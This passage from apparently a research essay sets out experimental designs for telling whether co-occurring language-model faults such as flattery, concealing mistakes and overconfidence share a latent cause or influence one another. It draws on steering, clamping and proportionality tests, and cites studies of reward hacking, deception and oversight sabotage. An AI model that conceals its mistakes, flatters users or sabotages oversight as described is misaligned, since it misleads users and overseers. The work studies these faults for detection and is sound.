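When the cases compared are checkpoints or fine-tuned copies of a model, a link between behaviours could form during training if learning one behaviour changes how further training affects another. The nodes are then lasting dispositions, such as tendencies to flatter or conceal, and no particular act of flattery causes a particular act of concealment. Comparing finished models from different companies adds no other way for one behaviour to affect another. If a direct link helps produce a correlation across these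 models, it must have operated during each model's training or in the conversations where the team measured both behaviours.

The choice of copies can create a correlation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to answer consistently suppressed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but amplified sycophancy, mainly in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. A set of base-model copies with different amounts of this training would probably show a negative correlation between the two faults, regardless of how they are related within any one copy.

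### Behaviours measured in separate conversations

Suppose a team tests flattery in 500 conversations and concealment in another 500, with frozen weights and no memory between conversations. Nothing in the flattery conversations can reach the concealment conversations, so flattery in one set can't have caused concealment in the other. For a single model, there is usually no correlation to explain either, because the conversations in one test aren't matched with those in the other. A correlation can appear only if the team pairs conversations that share something, such as a persona, or compares totals across several models.

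If the totals correlate across models, a supporter of the network account can still propose that links between the behaviours formed in training. The supporter might also suggest that the machinery for flattery runs during the concealment test without producing visible flattery, but machinery that drives flattery in one conversation and concealment in another is a common cause of both. To test whether one behaviour directly influences the other, the team has to measure both in the same conversation.

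### Why the weights are not an answer

One objection to this is that all of a model's behaviours come from its weights, so the weights are a common cause and the latent-cause account seems correct without an experiment.

For one fixed model, the objection fails because the weights don't vary. In the example with a correlation of 0.33, every conversation already has the same weights, so holding them fixed leaves the correlation unchanged. A constant cannot explain why two behaviours rise and fall together. Borsboom and colleagues put the general point as "a constant cannot be a cause", which is too strong in the ordinary sense of "cause", since with different weights the model might never flatter at all.

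Weights differ between models, and they determine how often a model shows each behaviour on a given set of prompts. Models with identical weights would therefore have no real differences in these rates left to correlate. This would be true whether one internal variable drove both flattery and concealment or the two relied on separate parts of the network that had become linked in training. Borsboom and colleagues similarly complain that using a person's position on a hidden variable as shorthand for whatever process led to their answer is trivially true but uninformative.

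A substantive common cause must be low-dimensional, meaning one number or a few rather than billions. It must also vary across the cases being compared, so explaining a correlation across conversations requires a variable that differs between conversations. Changing it must change several behaviours, and holding it fixed must remove the correlation between them. Screening off the correlation in this way is not enough on its own, because a total computed from the behaviours can do that too.

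OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides a possible example. It describes a copy of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. The copy was more deceptive than a comparison model in tests of deception about tools, sabotage of oversight and invention of impossible facts. An internal feature that the paper labels "toxic persona" was also more active. This feature is a single number that differs between the two copies, so it is the right kind of variable for comparing them. The difference in activity does not, on its own, show that the feature causes the deception.

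Every case must also use the same variable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took a direction for "evil" from each of several successive checkpoints of a model and added each direction, at the same strength, to one finished model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO. The direction from the checkpoint at 210 billion tokens (pieces of training text) raised the judge's score by 2.8 points, which could be chance. The direction from 6 trillion tokens raised it by 19.9 points, and the one from 13.1 trillion by only 7.0. Before comparing the "amount of evil" across checkpoints, a team should therefore check that it is measuring the same thing in each.

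### Scoring behaviours without creating the correlation

A familiar name such as "sycophancy" may cover several behaviours that need separate scores. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that the existing naturalistic tests of it mostly measure agreement with the user and barely measure praise. A team that intervened on flattery and scored the result with such a test would mostly be measuring agreement.

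Overlapping test items can easily make separate behaviours look like one trait. If two ten-item checklists share three items, and all the items are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the checklist totals will still correlate at 0.3. Items can also overlap when their wording differs. "Avoids criticism" on a flattery checklist and "does not mention the problem" on a concealment checklist may both describe the same missing sentence.

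Different questionnaires can also elicit the same general style of answering. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one component that explained 47.1% of the variance. It partly reflected how readily a model endorses statements about subjective states and bodily experiences. This tendency could raise or lower scores on many questionnaires on unrelated subjects. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) is even more sceptical, as its title indicates. Shuffling the answer options and wording some items in reverse would help a team detect such habits, but scoring what the model does seems safer than asking it to describe itself.

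A shared grader is harder to avoid, because many studies use a language model as the judge. Suppose flattery and concealment are unrelated, but the judge's overall impression of an answer affects both scores and accounts for a quarter of the variance in each. The scores will then correlate at 0.25. Some of the correlation in *The Granularity Gap* may have arisen this way. *Machine individuality* (2026), a study of how models rate words, found that the best predictor of a model's departures from the consensus on one scale was its own departures on other scales. A judge with similar habits would bias its scores for different behaviours in related ways.

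Using a different judge for each behaviour helps only as far as the judges' errors are unrelated. In the example, if the two judges' impressions correlate at 0.5, the scores still correlate at 0.125. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Judges can also disagree so much that their scores carry little information about the text. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared scores from seven providers' models and attributed only 34.4% of the variation to differences between the texts.

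Where possible, it is better to score events that need no judgement. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes such tests, for example checking whether a model makes a forbidden tool call. For faults that need a judge, the team can score each one in a separate call to the judge, and cut the opening praise from the transcript before the judge looks for concealed mistakes.

Even a clear event can depend on another behaviour by definition. A model can abandon a correct answer under pressure only if it gave one first, so a simple count of such reversals partly measures accuracy. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) therefore calculates the rate only over questions the model first answered correctly. This removes the arithmetical link, but each model is then scored on its own set of questions, and these sets may differ in difficulty.

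Averaging over different situations can hide a real effect. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined models trained to reduce one kind of social bias. On average, other kinds of bias did not get worse, but in ambiguous contexts bias worsened for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Finally, a behaviour must vary before its correlation with other behaviours can be measured. In *Strangers to Themselves*, two settings of GPT-5.5 made no forbidden tool calls in any of the ten test conditions. A short pilot would show which behaviours are common enough to study.

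## Writing down what each account predicts

Once a team has chosen its behaviours and cases, it can work out what each account implies for an experiment before running it. The calculations depend on the difference between observing a variable's value and setting it. A high thermometer reading is evidence that the room is hot, but holding a match to the bulb raises the reading without heating the room.

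### Observing flattery and forcing it

In the three-fault example, each fault appears in half of all conversations, and each pair of faults has a correlation of 0.615. If the team looks only at conversations that contain flattery, it finds an unmentioned mistake in 81% of them. The network model and the latent-cause model both predict this figure. If the team instead makes the language model flatter the user in every conversation, the probability to calculate is P(x₂ = +1 | do(x₁ = +1)) rather than P(x₂ = +1 | x₁ = +1), where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set.

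On the latent-cause account, forcing flattery leaves concealment at 50% because it doesn't change θ. Conversations where flattery occurs unforced contain more concealment because they tend to have a high θ. On the network account, flattery makes concealment more likely whatever produced the flattery, so forcing it raises concealment to 81% once the network settles. If the team suppresses flattery instead, concealment falls to 19% on the network account and stays at 50% on the latent-cause account.

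Models with identical probabilities can disagree here because an intervention replaces one part of a mechanism and leaves the rest alone, and the two models have different parts. In the latent-cause model, forcing flattery replaces the curve that links flattery to θ. The distribution of θ and the other two curves stay in place, so

P(x₂, x₃ | do(x₁ = +1)) = ∫ f(θ) P(x₂ | θ) P(x₃ | θ) dθ

which doesn't involve x₁ at all. In the network model, forcing flattery replaces the rule that makes flattery depend on the other two faults, but the other two still depend on flattery. Epskamp and colleagues make the same point about treating insomnia in people with depression, which should relieve feelings of worthlessness only if insomnia influences them.

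Forcing flattery also lowers the correlation between concealment and overconfidence, the two faults that the team leaves alone, from 0.615 to 0.38 in the network, because variation in flattery was producing some of it. Under the latent cause, the correlation stays at 0.615. The team could also toss a coin before each conversation to decide whether to force or suppress flattery. Flattery would still appear in half of the conversations, but its correlation with concealment would drop to zero under the latent cause and stay at 0.615 in the network.

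A language model may finish a short answer before the network has come close to settling, in which case the effect will be smaller than at equilibrium. For example, suppose the two unforced faults start at 50% and the network updates them in turn, using the formula for one behaviour given the others. Concealment rises to 69% on the first update, overconfidence then rises to 76%, and concealment reaches 79% on its second update.

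The predictions also depend on the order in which the behaviours appear. If the model usually mentions its mistakes at the start of an answer and flatters the user at the end, forcing the flattery can't affect whether it concealed mistakes earlier in that answer, even if concealment makes flattery more likely. A team that finds no effect should therefore also force concealment and check whether flattery changes.

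Few practical interventions control a behaviour completely. *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) distinguishes hard interventions, which control a variable so fully that nothing else influences it, from soft ones, which leave the existing influences in place. A prompt that encourages praise is a soft intervention on flattery. If it raises flattery's bias in the network from 0 to 0.5, flattery rises from 50% to 73% and concealment from 50% to 64%. The latent-cause account still predicts no change in concealment. A soft intervention therefore tests the same prediction, but the team needs more conversations to detect the smaller effect.

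Not every effect of a behaviour is evidence for the network account. Flattery may lead users to rate an answer more highly, which is compatible with either account if the ratings don't affect the model's other behaviours. Epskamp and colleagues compare two ways of measuring the temperature of water, using a thermometer and boiling an egg in it. Only the egg satisfies hunger, but the water's temperature is still the common cause of the thermometer reading and the boiled egg.

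### Setting the common cause

If the faults have a common cause and the team can hold it fixed, the faults are uncorrelated whatever its value, though the value affects how common they are. With θ clamped at 1, each fault appears in 80% of conversations, and any two appear together in 65%, about what we would expect by chance. With θ clamped at −1, each appears in 20%.

In a network, the correlation also disappears among conversations with the same computed θ, as the equivalence proof showed. But θ is then only a number the analyst calculated, and changing it would not reduce flattery. Setting a candidate common cause can therefore reveal that it isn't one, even if it passes the screening-off test.

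An internal direction in a language model might also be the middle link in a chain between two behaviours, rather than their common cause. Romeijn and Williamson (2018) illustrate this possibility with depression, fear and loathing in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling*. Suppose fear and loathing are unrelated among people with the same level of depression. Depression might cause both, but fear might also cause depression, which then causes loathing, or loathing might cause depression, which then causes fear. We can't tell these three structures apart by observation alone. If an intervention on depression changes both fear and loathing, depression is the common cause. If only loathing changes, the chain starts with fear, and if only fear changes, it starts with loathing.

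A feature inside a model could likewise carry the influence of flattery on concealment. Clamping it would remove the correlation between the two behaviours, just as clamping a common cause would, even though the feature is part of the edge from flattery to concealment. To tell the two cases apart, the team would have to raise the feature and check whether flattery increases. It should also examine the behaviours at the right time, because a feature that carries the influence of earlier flattery might still affect later flattery.

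### Cutting a link

In the network, the team could remove the influence between flattery and concealment while leaving both behaviours free to vary. Setting their coupling to zero lowers their correlation from 0.615 to 0.214. Some correlation remains because both are still coupled to overconfidence. Each behaviour's correlation with overconfidence falls from 0.615 to 0.462, and the correlation between flattery and concealment is the product of those two correlations, 0.462 × 0.462.

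The latent-cause model has no such edge. The closest equivalent is to make flattery insensitive to θ, which removes its correlation with the other two faults. The correlation between concealment and overconfidence stays at 0.615 because θ still drives both. In the network model, cutting both of flattery's edges lowers that correlation to 0.462. A team that disconnects one behaviour should therefore check the correlation between the others.

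Cutting a link is much harder than forcing a behaviour, but a team can learn about a single link by forcing behaviours alone. Suppose the team forces overconfidence on throughout and then switches flattery on and off. If there is a direct link from flattery to concealment, concealment will move between 88% and 50%. If there isn't, concealment will stay at 73%, because the only other route from flattery to concealment runs through overconfidence, which the team holds fixed.

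Even so, forcing nodes can miss differences between networks. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes two computer models of the retina. One has the natural density of connections between two layers of cells. The other blocks 40% of these connections and makes the rest about 1.67 times as strong, which keeps the average input to the second layer the same. The two models responded similarly when the researchers clamped cells, but changing the strength of the connections revealed the difference. Similarly, flattery could have the same total effect on concealment in two language models, but act through one strong internal route in one model and several weak routes in the other.

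Epskamp and colleagues also predict that strengthening the links makes a network more sensitive to small disturbances. In a weakly connected network of depression symptoms, only a severe blow such as the death of a spouse might set off a depression, but in a strongly connected one an annoying phone call might be enough. The three-fault network is too small for a real tipping point, but it shows the amplification. Raising every bias from 0 to 0.1 increases the probability of each fault from 50% to 55% if there are no links, to 61% with couplings of 0.5, and to 64% with couplings of 1. A latent-cause model has no links to strengthen, so its correlations change only if someone alters the effect or the range of the latent variable, or the noise in the individual behaviours.

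### What intervention data identify when the structure is known

Romeijn and Williamson's main result covers only how to estimate a model's parameters when the causal structure is already known. Their model has one hidden cause, depression, which is either present or absent, and two yes/no effects, fear and loathing, with no direct link between them. It has five parameters: the probability of depression, and the probabilities of fear and of loathing, each with and without depression. A survey gives the frequencies of the four combinations of fear and loathing, which must add up to one, so it supplies only three independent numbers. Infinitely many sets of parameters fit any such survey equally well.

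The same problem arises if approval-seeking is either on or off in each conversation and is the only reason that flattery and concealment go together. These two versions of the model are indistinguishable until the team intervenes:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery with approval-seeking on / off | 80% / 20% | 95% / 5% |
| Concealment with approval-seeking on / off | 80% / 20% | 70% / 30% |
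| **Approval-seeking on in 50% of conversations** | | |
| Flattery | 50% | 50% |
| Concealment | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 34% | 34% |
| **Approval-seeking on in 25% of conversations** | | |
| Flattery | 35% | 27.5% |
| Concealment | 35% | 40% |
| Both | 19% | 17.8% |

Romeijn and Williamson assume that a treatment changes the probability of the hidden cause but not how the cause produces its effects. The treatment then adds one unknown, the new probability of the cause, and three new frequencies, for a total of six parameters and six frequencies. They prove that, apart from extreme cases, any solution is unique up to swapping the labels "depressed" and "not depressed". Knowing that the treatment reduces depression is enough to tell which label is which, and the experimenter doesn't need to know by how much. The treatment may also change other things, as long as they don't cause fear or loathing.

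The result doesn't prove that a hidden cause exists, because the calculation assumes one. With six numbers and six unknowns, the team can barely test that assumption. Some sets of frequencies fit no possible parameters, and Romeijn and Williamson would then look for a richer model. The team could test the assumption much better by adding a third behaviour, since the model would have eight parameters and the two rounds of data would supply fourteen independent frequencies.

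*Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) gives conditions under which researchers can reconstruct how several hidden variables influence one another and the observed variables, except for the direction of some links. Researchers don't need to know how many hidden variables there are or which one each intervention changed. But the method assumes that the observed variables never influence one another directly, so it can't test the network account.

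Jiang and Aragam also explain why it helps to know what an intervention changed. Suppose two variables, X₁ and X₂, are linked but become independent when an experimenter controls one of them. If the experimenter controlled X₁, the influence must have run from X₂ to X₁, because controlling X₁ cuts off its normal influences. If the experimenter doesn't know which variable the intervention controlled, the influence could have run in either direction. A team that steers a model "against flattery" therefore needs separate evidence that it has changed flattery or a cause of flattery.

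### The proportionality test

If an intervention changes behaviours by changing a single common cause, a behaviour with twice the loading on that cause should change twice as much. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, turn this idea into a formal test. They distinguish a basic factor model, in which one latent variable accounts for the correlations, from a structural model, in which everything that influences the measures acts through the latent variable and the measures themselves have no effect on later outcomes. They argue that when the basic model fits, researchers routinely assume the structural one without testing it.

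Their Theorem 1 makes two assumptions. Each measure must be continuous and follow the one-factor model introduced earlier, Xᵢ = λᵢη + eᵢ, with an error that averages zero and is independent of η. In addition, some other variable Z must be independent of the measures once η is known. Then, for any two measures i and j and any two values z and z* of Z,

λᵢ [E(Xⱼ | Z = z) − E(Xⱼ | Z = z*)] = λⱼ [E(Xᵢ | Z = z) − E(Xᵢ | Z = z*)]

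E stands for an average. The proof starts from the fact that Z is related to Xᵢ only through η, so the average of Xᵢ at Z = z is λᵢ times the average of η at Z = z. When Z changes from z* to z, the average of Xᵢ therefore changes by λᵢ times the change in the average of η. That change in η is the same for every measure, so dividing each measure's change by its loading, λᵢ, gives the same number.

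Suppose a judge rates flattery, concealment and overconfidence on continuous scales with a variance of one, and the correlations are 0.48 (flattery and concealment), 0.32 (flattery and overconfidence) and 0.24 (concealment and overconfidence). A single factor, η, fits these correlations exactly, with loadings of 0.8 for flattery, 0.6 for concealment and 0.4 for overconfidence. If steering the model along a candidate common cause raises η by 0.5, the three ratings should rise by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

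| Behaviour | Loading | Predicted change | Observed change | Observed change ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Concealment | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Overconfidence | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If the observed changes are 0.40, 0.05 and 0.20, no single shift in η can explain them. With 1,000 steered and 1,000 unsteered conversations, the standard error of each change is about 0.045, so a shortfall of 0.25 in concealment is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team can reject the hypothesis that steering acted only through a single common cause with these loadings.

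VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire with five items that people rate from 1 to 7. The scale has performed well in conventional tests, and one factor seems to explain much of the variation in the answers. Kim and colleagues reported in 2020 that, over four years, people in the top third of scores were 0.74 times as likely to die as those in the bottom third. Taken separately, four items had ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", had a ratio of 0.98, so it was practically unrelated to mortality.

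Here Z was whether the person died, an outcome rather than a treatment. The theorem still applies, and researchers don't need to adjust for confounders such as poor health. If poor health affects both life satisfaction and mortality, its association with the items must still run through the latent variable. With data from 12,135 people, the test rejected the structural model (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹).

That calculation estimated the loadings from the correlations, which gives wrong estimates if the measures' errors are correlated. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore devised a second test that doesn't use the loadings. It requires at least three values of Z and checks whether the changes in the measures stay in the same ratios from one value to the next. They formed four groups by combining mortality with earlier exercise, and the test again rejected the structural model, this time with data from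 10,362 people.

### What a rejection means

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say that a rejection doesn't show which causal structure is right. The five items might affect mortality separately, there might be several latent variables, or the latent variable and the items might both have effects. They also don't recommend abandoning the scale, since an average of several aspects of life satisfaction can be useful even if no single variable underlies it.

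In the steering example, the small change in concealment could also come from a fat-handed intervention. Suppose a single common cause produces the correlations, and the steering vector raises it by 0.5 but also directly lowers concealment by 0.25. This would produce exactly the observed changes of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.20. The team would be wrong to conclude from these changes that there is no common cause, because they show only that steering did not act solely through it.

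The structural model is stricter than the latent-cause account needs to be, because it requires *every* outside influence to act through the latent variable. An intervention that forces flattery bypasses the latent variable by design, so it changes flattery alone and violates the theorem's equation even if a latent cause explains every correlation. The proportionality test therefore suits interventions on a candidate common cause, while interventions on single behaviours need a separate analysis.

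No real model will satisfy the equation exactly, so a team that can generate a million conversations will detect trivial departures from it. It seems better to report the ratio of change to loading for each behaviour, with its uncertainty, than only whether the test rejected the equation.

### What passing means

Passing a single test is weak evidence for a common cause, because several other structures can pass it too. In the symmetrical three-fault network, the earlier push of 0.1 on every bias raises each fault from 50% to 61%. A common cause would also produce equal changes, because the three loadings in the equivalent latent-cause model are equal. An intervention that affects all the behaviours directly can therefore produce the same pattern as a common cause if its effects happen to be the right sizes.

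Theorem 1 can hold even when the behaviours influence one another, so passing the test doesn't rule out direct links between them. Suppose the latent variable η affects flattery with a loading of 0.8 and affects concealment only through flattery, with each unit of flattery adding 0.75 units of concealment. The total effect of η on concealment is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and raising η by 0.5 still changes the three ratings by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20.

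If the team estimates the loadings from correlations, the same structure can make the test appear to fail even though the steering acted only through the latent variable. The correlation between flattery and concealment is now 0.75 instead of 0.48, and fitting one factor gives loadings of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.32. Dividing the changes by these loadings gives unequal ratios of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.63.

The test without loadings avoids this error, but a team has to choose the values of Z carefully. Using three strengths of the same steering vector would satisfy the formal requirement but show very little. If the vector acts on each behaviour directly and its effects grow in proportion to its strength, doubling the strength doubles every change, and the ratios stay constant even without a common cause. The team would learn more by comparing different kinds of intervention, such as a steering vector, a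 change of persona and a fine-tuned copy. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say that passing many tests with different treatments and outcomes would be evidence for the structural model, but not proof.

### Yes/no behaviours

The theorem applies to continuous measures, but many behaviours are either present or absent. Under the logistic model, equal loadings don't imply equal changes in probability. Suppose two behaviours both have a slope of 1.414, but one has a 50% chance of appearing at θ = 0 and the other at θ = 2. Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the common behaviour from 50% to 80% and the rare one from 6% to 20%. A team that applied the proportionality test to these percentages would wrongly reject a common cause.

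Using log-odds solves this problem when θ has the same value in every conversation. A behaviour's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it appears to the chance that it doesn't. They equal aᵢ(θ − bᵢ), so a shift in θ changes them in proportion to the slope aᵢ. In the example, the log-odds of both behaviours change by 1.414.

When θ varies between conversations, even the changes in the log-odds of overall rates aren't exactly proportional to the behaviours' slopes. Suppose θ is −2 in half of the conversations and 2 in the other half. Two behaviours both have a slope of 1, but one has a 50% chance of occurring at θ = 0 and the other at θ = 2. If the team raises θ by 1 in every conversation, the log-odds of the overall rate rise by 0.45 for the first behaviour and 0.60 for the second, although their slopes are equal. The team should therefore fit the whole logistic model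 to the conversations from before and after the intervention, letting only the distribution of θ change, and check whether it reproduces the new rates.

In educational testing, differential item functioning is a kind of misfit in which people with the same θ have different chances of giving an answer depending on their group. Kruis and Maris imagine a personality test on which managers endorse certain items more often than other people with the same trait score. Here, the groups are conversations with and without the intervention. If concealment is less common in steered conversations than in unsteered ones with the same θ, steering has affected concealment by a route other than θ.

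The two-state model that Romeijn and Williamson use is an exception, because changes in its percentages are exactly proportional. In Version A, switching on approval-seeking changes flattery and concealment by 60 points each, and the intervention lowered them by 15 points each. In Version B, switching it on changes them by 90 and 40 points, and the intervention lowered them in the same ratio, by 22.5 and 10 points. If a candidate common cause is mostly either on or off, rather than varying by degree, the team can work with the percentages directly.

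### Common causes and direct links together

If a trait has both a common cause and some direct links, the team can roughly measure each by comparing conversations it only observes with ones where it sets a behaviour itself. Suppose flattery has a loading of 0.8 on the latent variable η, and concealment depends on both η and flattery, X₂ = 0.6η + 0.2X₁ + e₂. In untouched conversations, concealment is on average 0.68 units higher for each extra unit of flattery. If the team raises flattery by one unit itself, concealment rises by only 0.2. The remaining 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) comes from the common cause.

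If concealment also influences flattery, the comparison can mislead, because flattery would predict concealment better than forcing flattery changes it, even without a common cause. When one variable directly influences another, *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) tests for a hidden common cause by first setting the variables that directly influence the first. It then compares the second variable's behaviour when the first is observed with its behaviour when the first is set. If the results still differ, the two variables also have a hidden common cause.

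If a trait has several latent causes, the changes after an intervention must be a weighted sum of several lists of loadings, one for each cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt show that this is testable in general if there are more measures than latent variables. But the team can't count the latent causes by forcing single behaviours, because the other behaviours stay the same whether there is one cause or five. To count them, the team has to intervene on the causes themselves.

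The table lists the predictions for the main interventions, assuming each intervention changes only its target. The numbers come from the three-fault example, and the last column covers the case where the common cause and the links all act in the same direction.

| Intervention | One latent cause | Network | Several latent causes | Latent cause with extra direct links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force behaviour 1 on | Behaviour 2 stays at 0.50 | Behaviour 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.81 once the network settles | No other behaviour changes | Behaviours downstream of behaviour 1 rise, but by less than the observed association suggests |
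| Force behaviour 1 on and measure the correlation between 2 and 3 | Stays at 0.615 | Falls to 0.38 | Does not change | Changes if behaviour 1 influences 2 or 3 |
| Hold the latent cause fixed | All correlations vanish | There is no such cause, and overwriting a score computed from the behaviours leaves every correlation at 0.615 | All correlations vanish only if the team fixes every shared cause | Correlations remain between linked behaviours |
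| Shift the latent cause | Each behaviour changes in proportion to its loading | There is no such cause, though pushing every behaviour directly can imitate one | Behaviours change in proportion to their loadings on the shifted cause, if the causes don't influence one another | Behaviours change in proportion to the cause's total effect, including its effect through the links |
| Cut the link between behaviours 1 and 2 | There is no link to cut, so the correlation stays at 0.615 | Their correlation falls from 0.615 to 0.214, and the other two correlations fall to 0.462 | There is no link to cut | Their correlation falls, but the part due to the common cause remains |

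## Finding a candidate common cause and changing it

To test these predictions, a team first has to find something inside the model that might be the common cause. Suppose it is studying five faults that tend to occur together: flattery, failing to mention mistakes, overconfidence, backing down when the user objects, and answering questions that rest on a false premise. The team uses the first three to find a candidate and sets the other two aside until it has chosen one. It also picks some abilities that shouldn't depend on seeking approval, such as arithmetic and translation, so it can tell when an intervention has simply damaged the model.

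### Three ways to extract a candidate

The easiest method is to take the difference in mean activations between conversations that contain the faults and conversations that don't. Both sets should use the same prompts, because otherwise the resulting direction may track the subject of the conversation.

A direction that separates the two sets well may still have little effect on what the model writes. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) studied directions for 50 concepts in four open models and measured how much a small push along each one changed the output in any way. Difference-in-means directions had 90% more effect than random directions of the same length. Directions from linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept, had 38% more. When they restricted the probes to the directions that most affected the output, steering improved by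 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection became only 3% worse.

A random direction is too weak a control for a difference-in-means candidate. A better control would be a difference-in-means direction for an unrelated contrast, such as formal versus informal English.

The second method is to search the features of a sparse autoencoder for ones that are more active when the faults occur. This avoids building a direction from the faults themselves, but testing so many features can produce false positives. Among 30,000 features unrelated to the faults, about 30 would pass a significance test at the 0.001 level by chance, so the team should confirm its choice on new conversations.

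The third method looks for a direction by intervening from the start. The team takes two conversations and replaces only the part of the first one's activation that lies along a direction u with the corresponding part from the second:

h′ = h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁)·u)u

This is activation patching applied to a single direction, also called an interchange intervention. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes Distributed Alignment Search, which adjusts one or several directions until the swaps change the language model's answers as a simple causal model predicts. One task in the paper asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The causal model has one variable for whether the price is above the lower bound and another for whether it is below the upper bound. If the search has located the first variable,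 swapping its value between two prompts should change the answer exactly when the causal model predicts a change.

Huang and colleagues then checked whether a model still computed such variables on unfamiliar inputs, such as ones with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. Across five tasks, this check was on average 13.84% better than earlier methods at predicting whether the model's answers were correct. This suggests that a candidate found by intervention may generalise better than one found by correlation alone.

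The method is harder to apply to a trait because, unlike whether a price is above a bound, how much approval-seeking a conversation should contain can't be calculated. The team would need a stand-in, such as pairs of conversations in which the user asks for either encouragement or blunt criticism. The search also selects a direction for its effect on a particular set of faults, so changes in those faults can't count as independent evidence.

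### Averaging can manufacture a shared direction

The first method can mislead because a direction averaged over several behaviours can move all of them even if they have nothing in common. Suppose the model's directions for flattery, concealment and overconfidence are at right angles to one another. Their average has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each. If each behaviour responds to the part of the steering vector that lies along its own direction, steering along the average will raise all three equally, but only because the team averaged their directions.

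The faults left out of the average can be used to test this. If backing down also has its own direction, at right angles to the others, the average has zero similarity with that direction and shouldn't affect backing down.

If each of the four directions is an equal mixture of a shared part and a unique part, averaging the first three dilutes their unique parts but keeps the shared one. The average has a similarity of 0.82 with each of the three directions used to build it and 0.61 with the direction for backing down. Steering along the average should therefore move backing down about 75% as much as the other behaviours, even though the team never used backing down to find it.

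The same problem affects proposals to assemble a trait from several vectors. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes that one form of sycophancy is flexibility plus sentimentality minus inquisitiveness, and predicts that adding this combination will make a model agree more often and offer fewer counter-suggestions. Jain and colleagues propose similar combinations, including one for passive agreement made of gentleness, flexibility, dependence and low prudence. A successful prediction would show that the combination can produce sycophancy, but not that these traits normally rise and fall together inside the model, because the researchers chose which traits to combine.

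If changing the candidate doesn't affect a fault that the team set aside, the result is harder to interpret. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most increase a concept's expression in one context and applied it in another. Its alignment with the concept was less than 10% of that of the best direction for the new context in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers. A candidate extracted from flattery in conversations about novels might therefore fail to affect false-premise questions about medicine, even if the two faults share a cause. The team should check that the candidate still changes flattery in the medical conversations before treating the failure as evidence against a common cause.

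### Changing the candidate by degrees

Once the team has a candidate, it should measure how much the candidate varies in ordinary conversations and choose steering strengths to match. For example, it could shift the candidate by half, one and two standard deviations in each direction. If the candidate is a cause, the faults should increase steadily with larger shifts in one direction and decrease with shifts in the other. Shifts far beyond this range put the model in states it never reaches by itself, so they are weaker evidence of how it normally works.

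Ablation tests whether the faults normally depend on the candidate. If steering increases the faults but removing the candidate leaves them at their usual level, the candidate can cause them but probably doesn't normally do so, unless other parts of the model compensate for the loss. Patching has the advantage of using a value from a real conversation. The team can swap the candidate's value between two conversations and see whether all five faults change.

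After every intervention, the team should score all five faults and the unrelated abilities. If arithmetic gets worse along with honesty, the intervention may have impaired the model generally. Fluency is worth checking too. Shafran and Geva found that, while the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to words that were among the most likely 2.5% before steering. Other words changed substantially in probability mainly at steering strengths where the text was no longer fluent.

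A fault that almost never occurs on a given prompt may therefore not respond to reasonable steering, whether or not the candidate causes it elsewhere. Shafran and Geva's formula shows why. For a small push, the change in the probability of words expressing a concept is approximately

capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much steering changes the output, and alignment is how well that change favours the concept. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability, so it is 0.5 when P is 50% and about 0.1 when P is 1%. In the experiments, low responsiveness reduced the effect of steering by 95%, low capacity reduced it by 84%, and low alignment could make steering suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

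For the proportionality test, the team should therefore fit the logistic model to yes/no behaviours and also avoid prompts on which a fault is nearly always present or nearly always absent.

The faults that the team set aside make the test stricter. Suppose the team rates backing down on a continuous scale, and the correlations in untouched conversations give it a loading of 0.5, compared with 0.8 for flattery. If steering raises flattery by 0.40, backing down should rise by 0.25. The team can record this prediction before looking at the result. Steering with an arbitrary mixture of vectors would probably not produce the predicted rise.

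### Holding the candidate fixed

Even if the behaviours change in proportion to the candidate, the candidate may not produce the correlation the team set out to explain. Alcohol makes people both louder and clumsier, but it can't explain why loud people tend to be clumsy at a party where nobody drinks.

Clamping is the equivalent of keeping everyone sober. At each word the team sets the candidate to a chosen value c:

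h′ = h + (c − h·u)u

Steering adds the same amount in every conversation, so the candidate still varies between conversations as much as it did before. Clamping removes that variation. If the variation causes the faults to occur together, their correlation should disappear under clamping. If the correlation stays the same, something else must be producing it. Screening off is therefore stronger evidence than a shared response to steering, which shows only that the candidate can change the faults.

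The team has to set the candidate cause's value, rather than just select conversations where it happens to be equal, because a score computed from the faults would also pass that weaker check.

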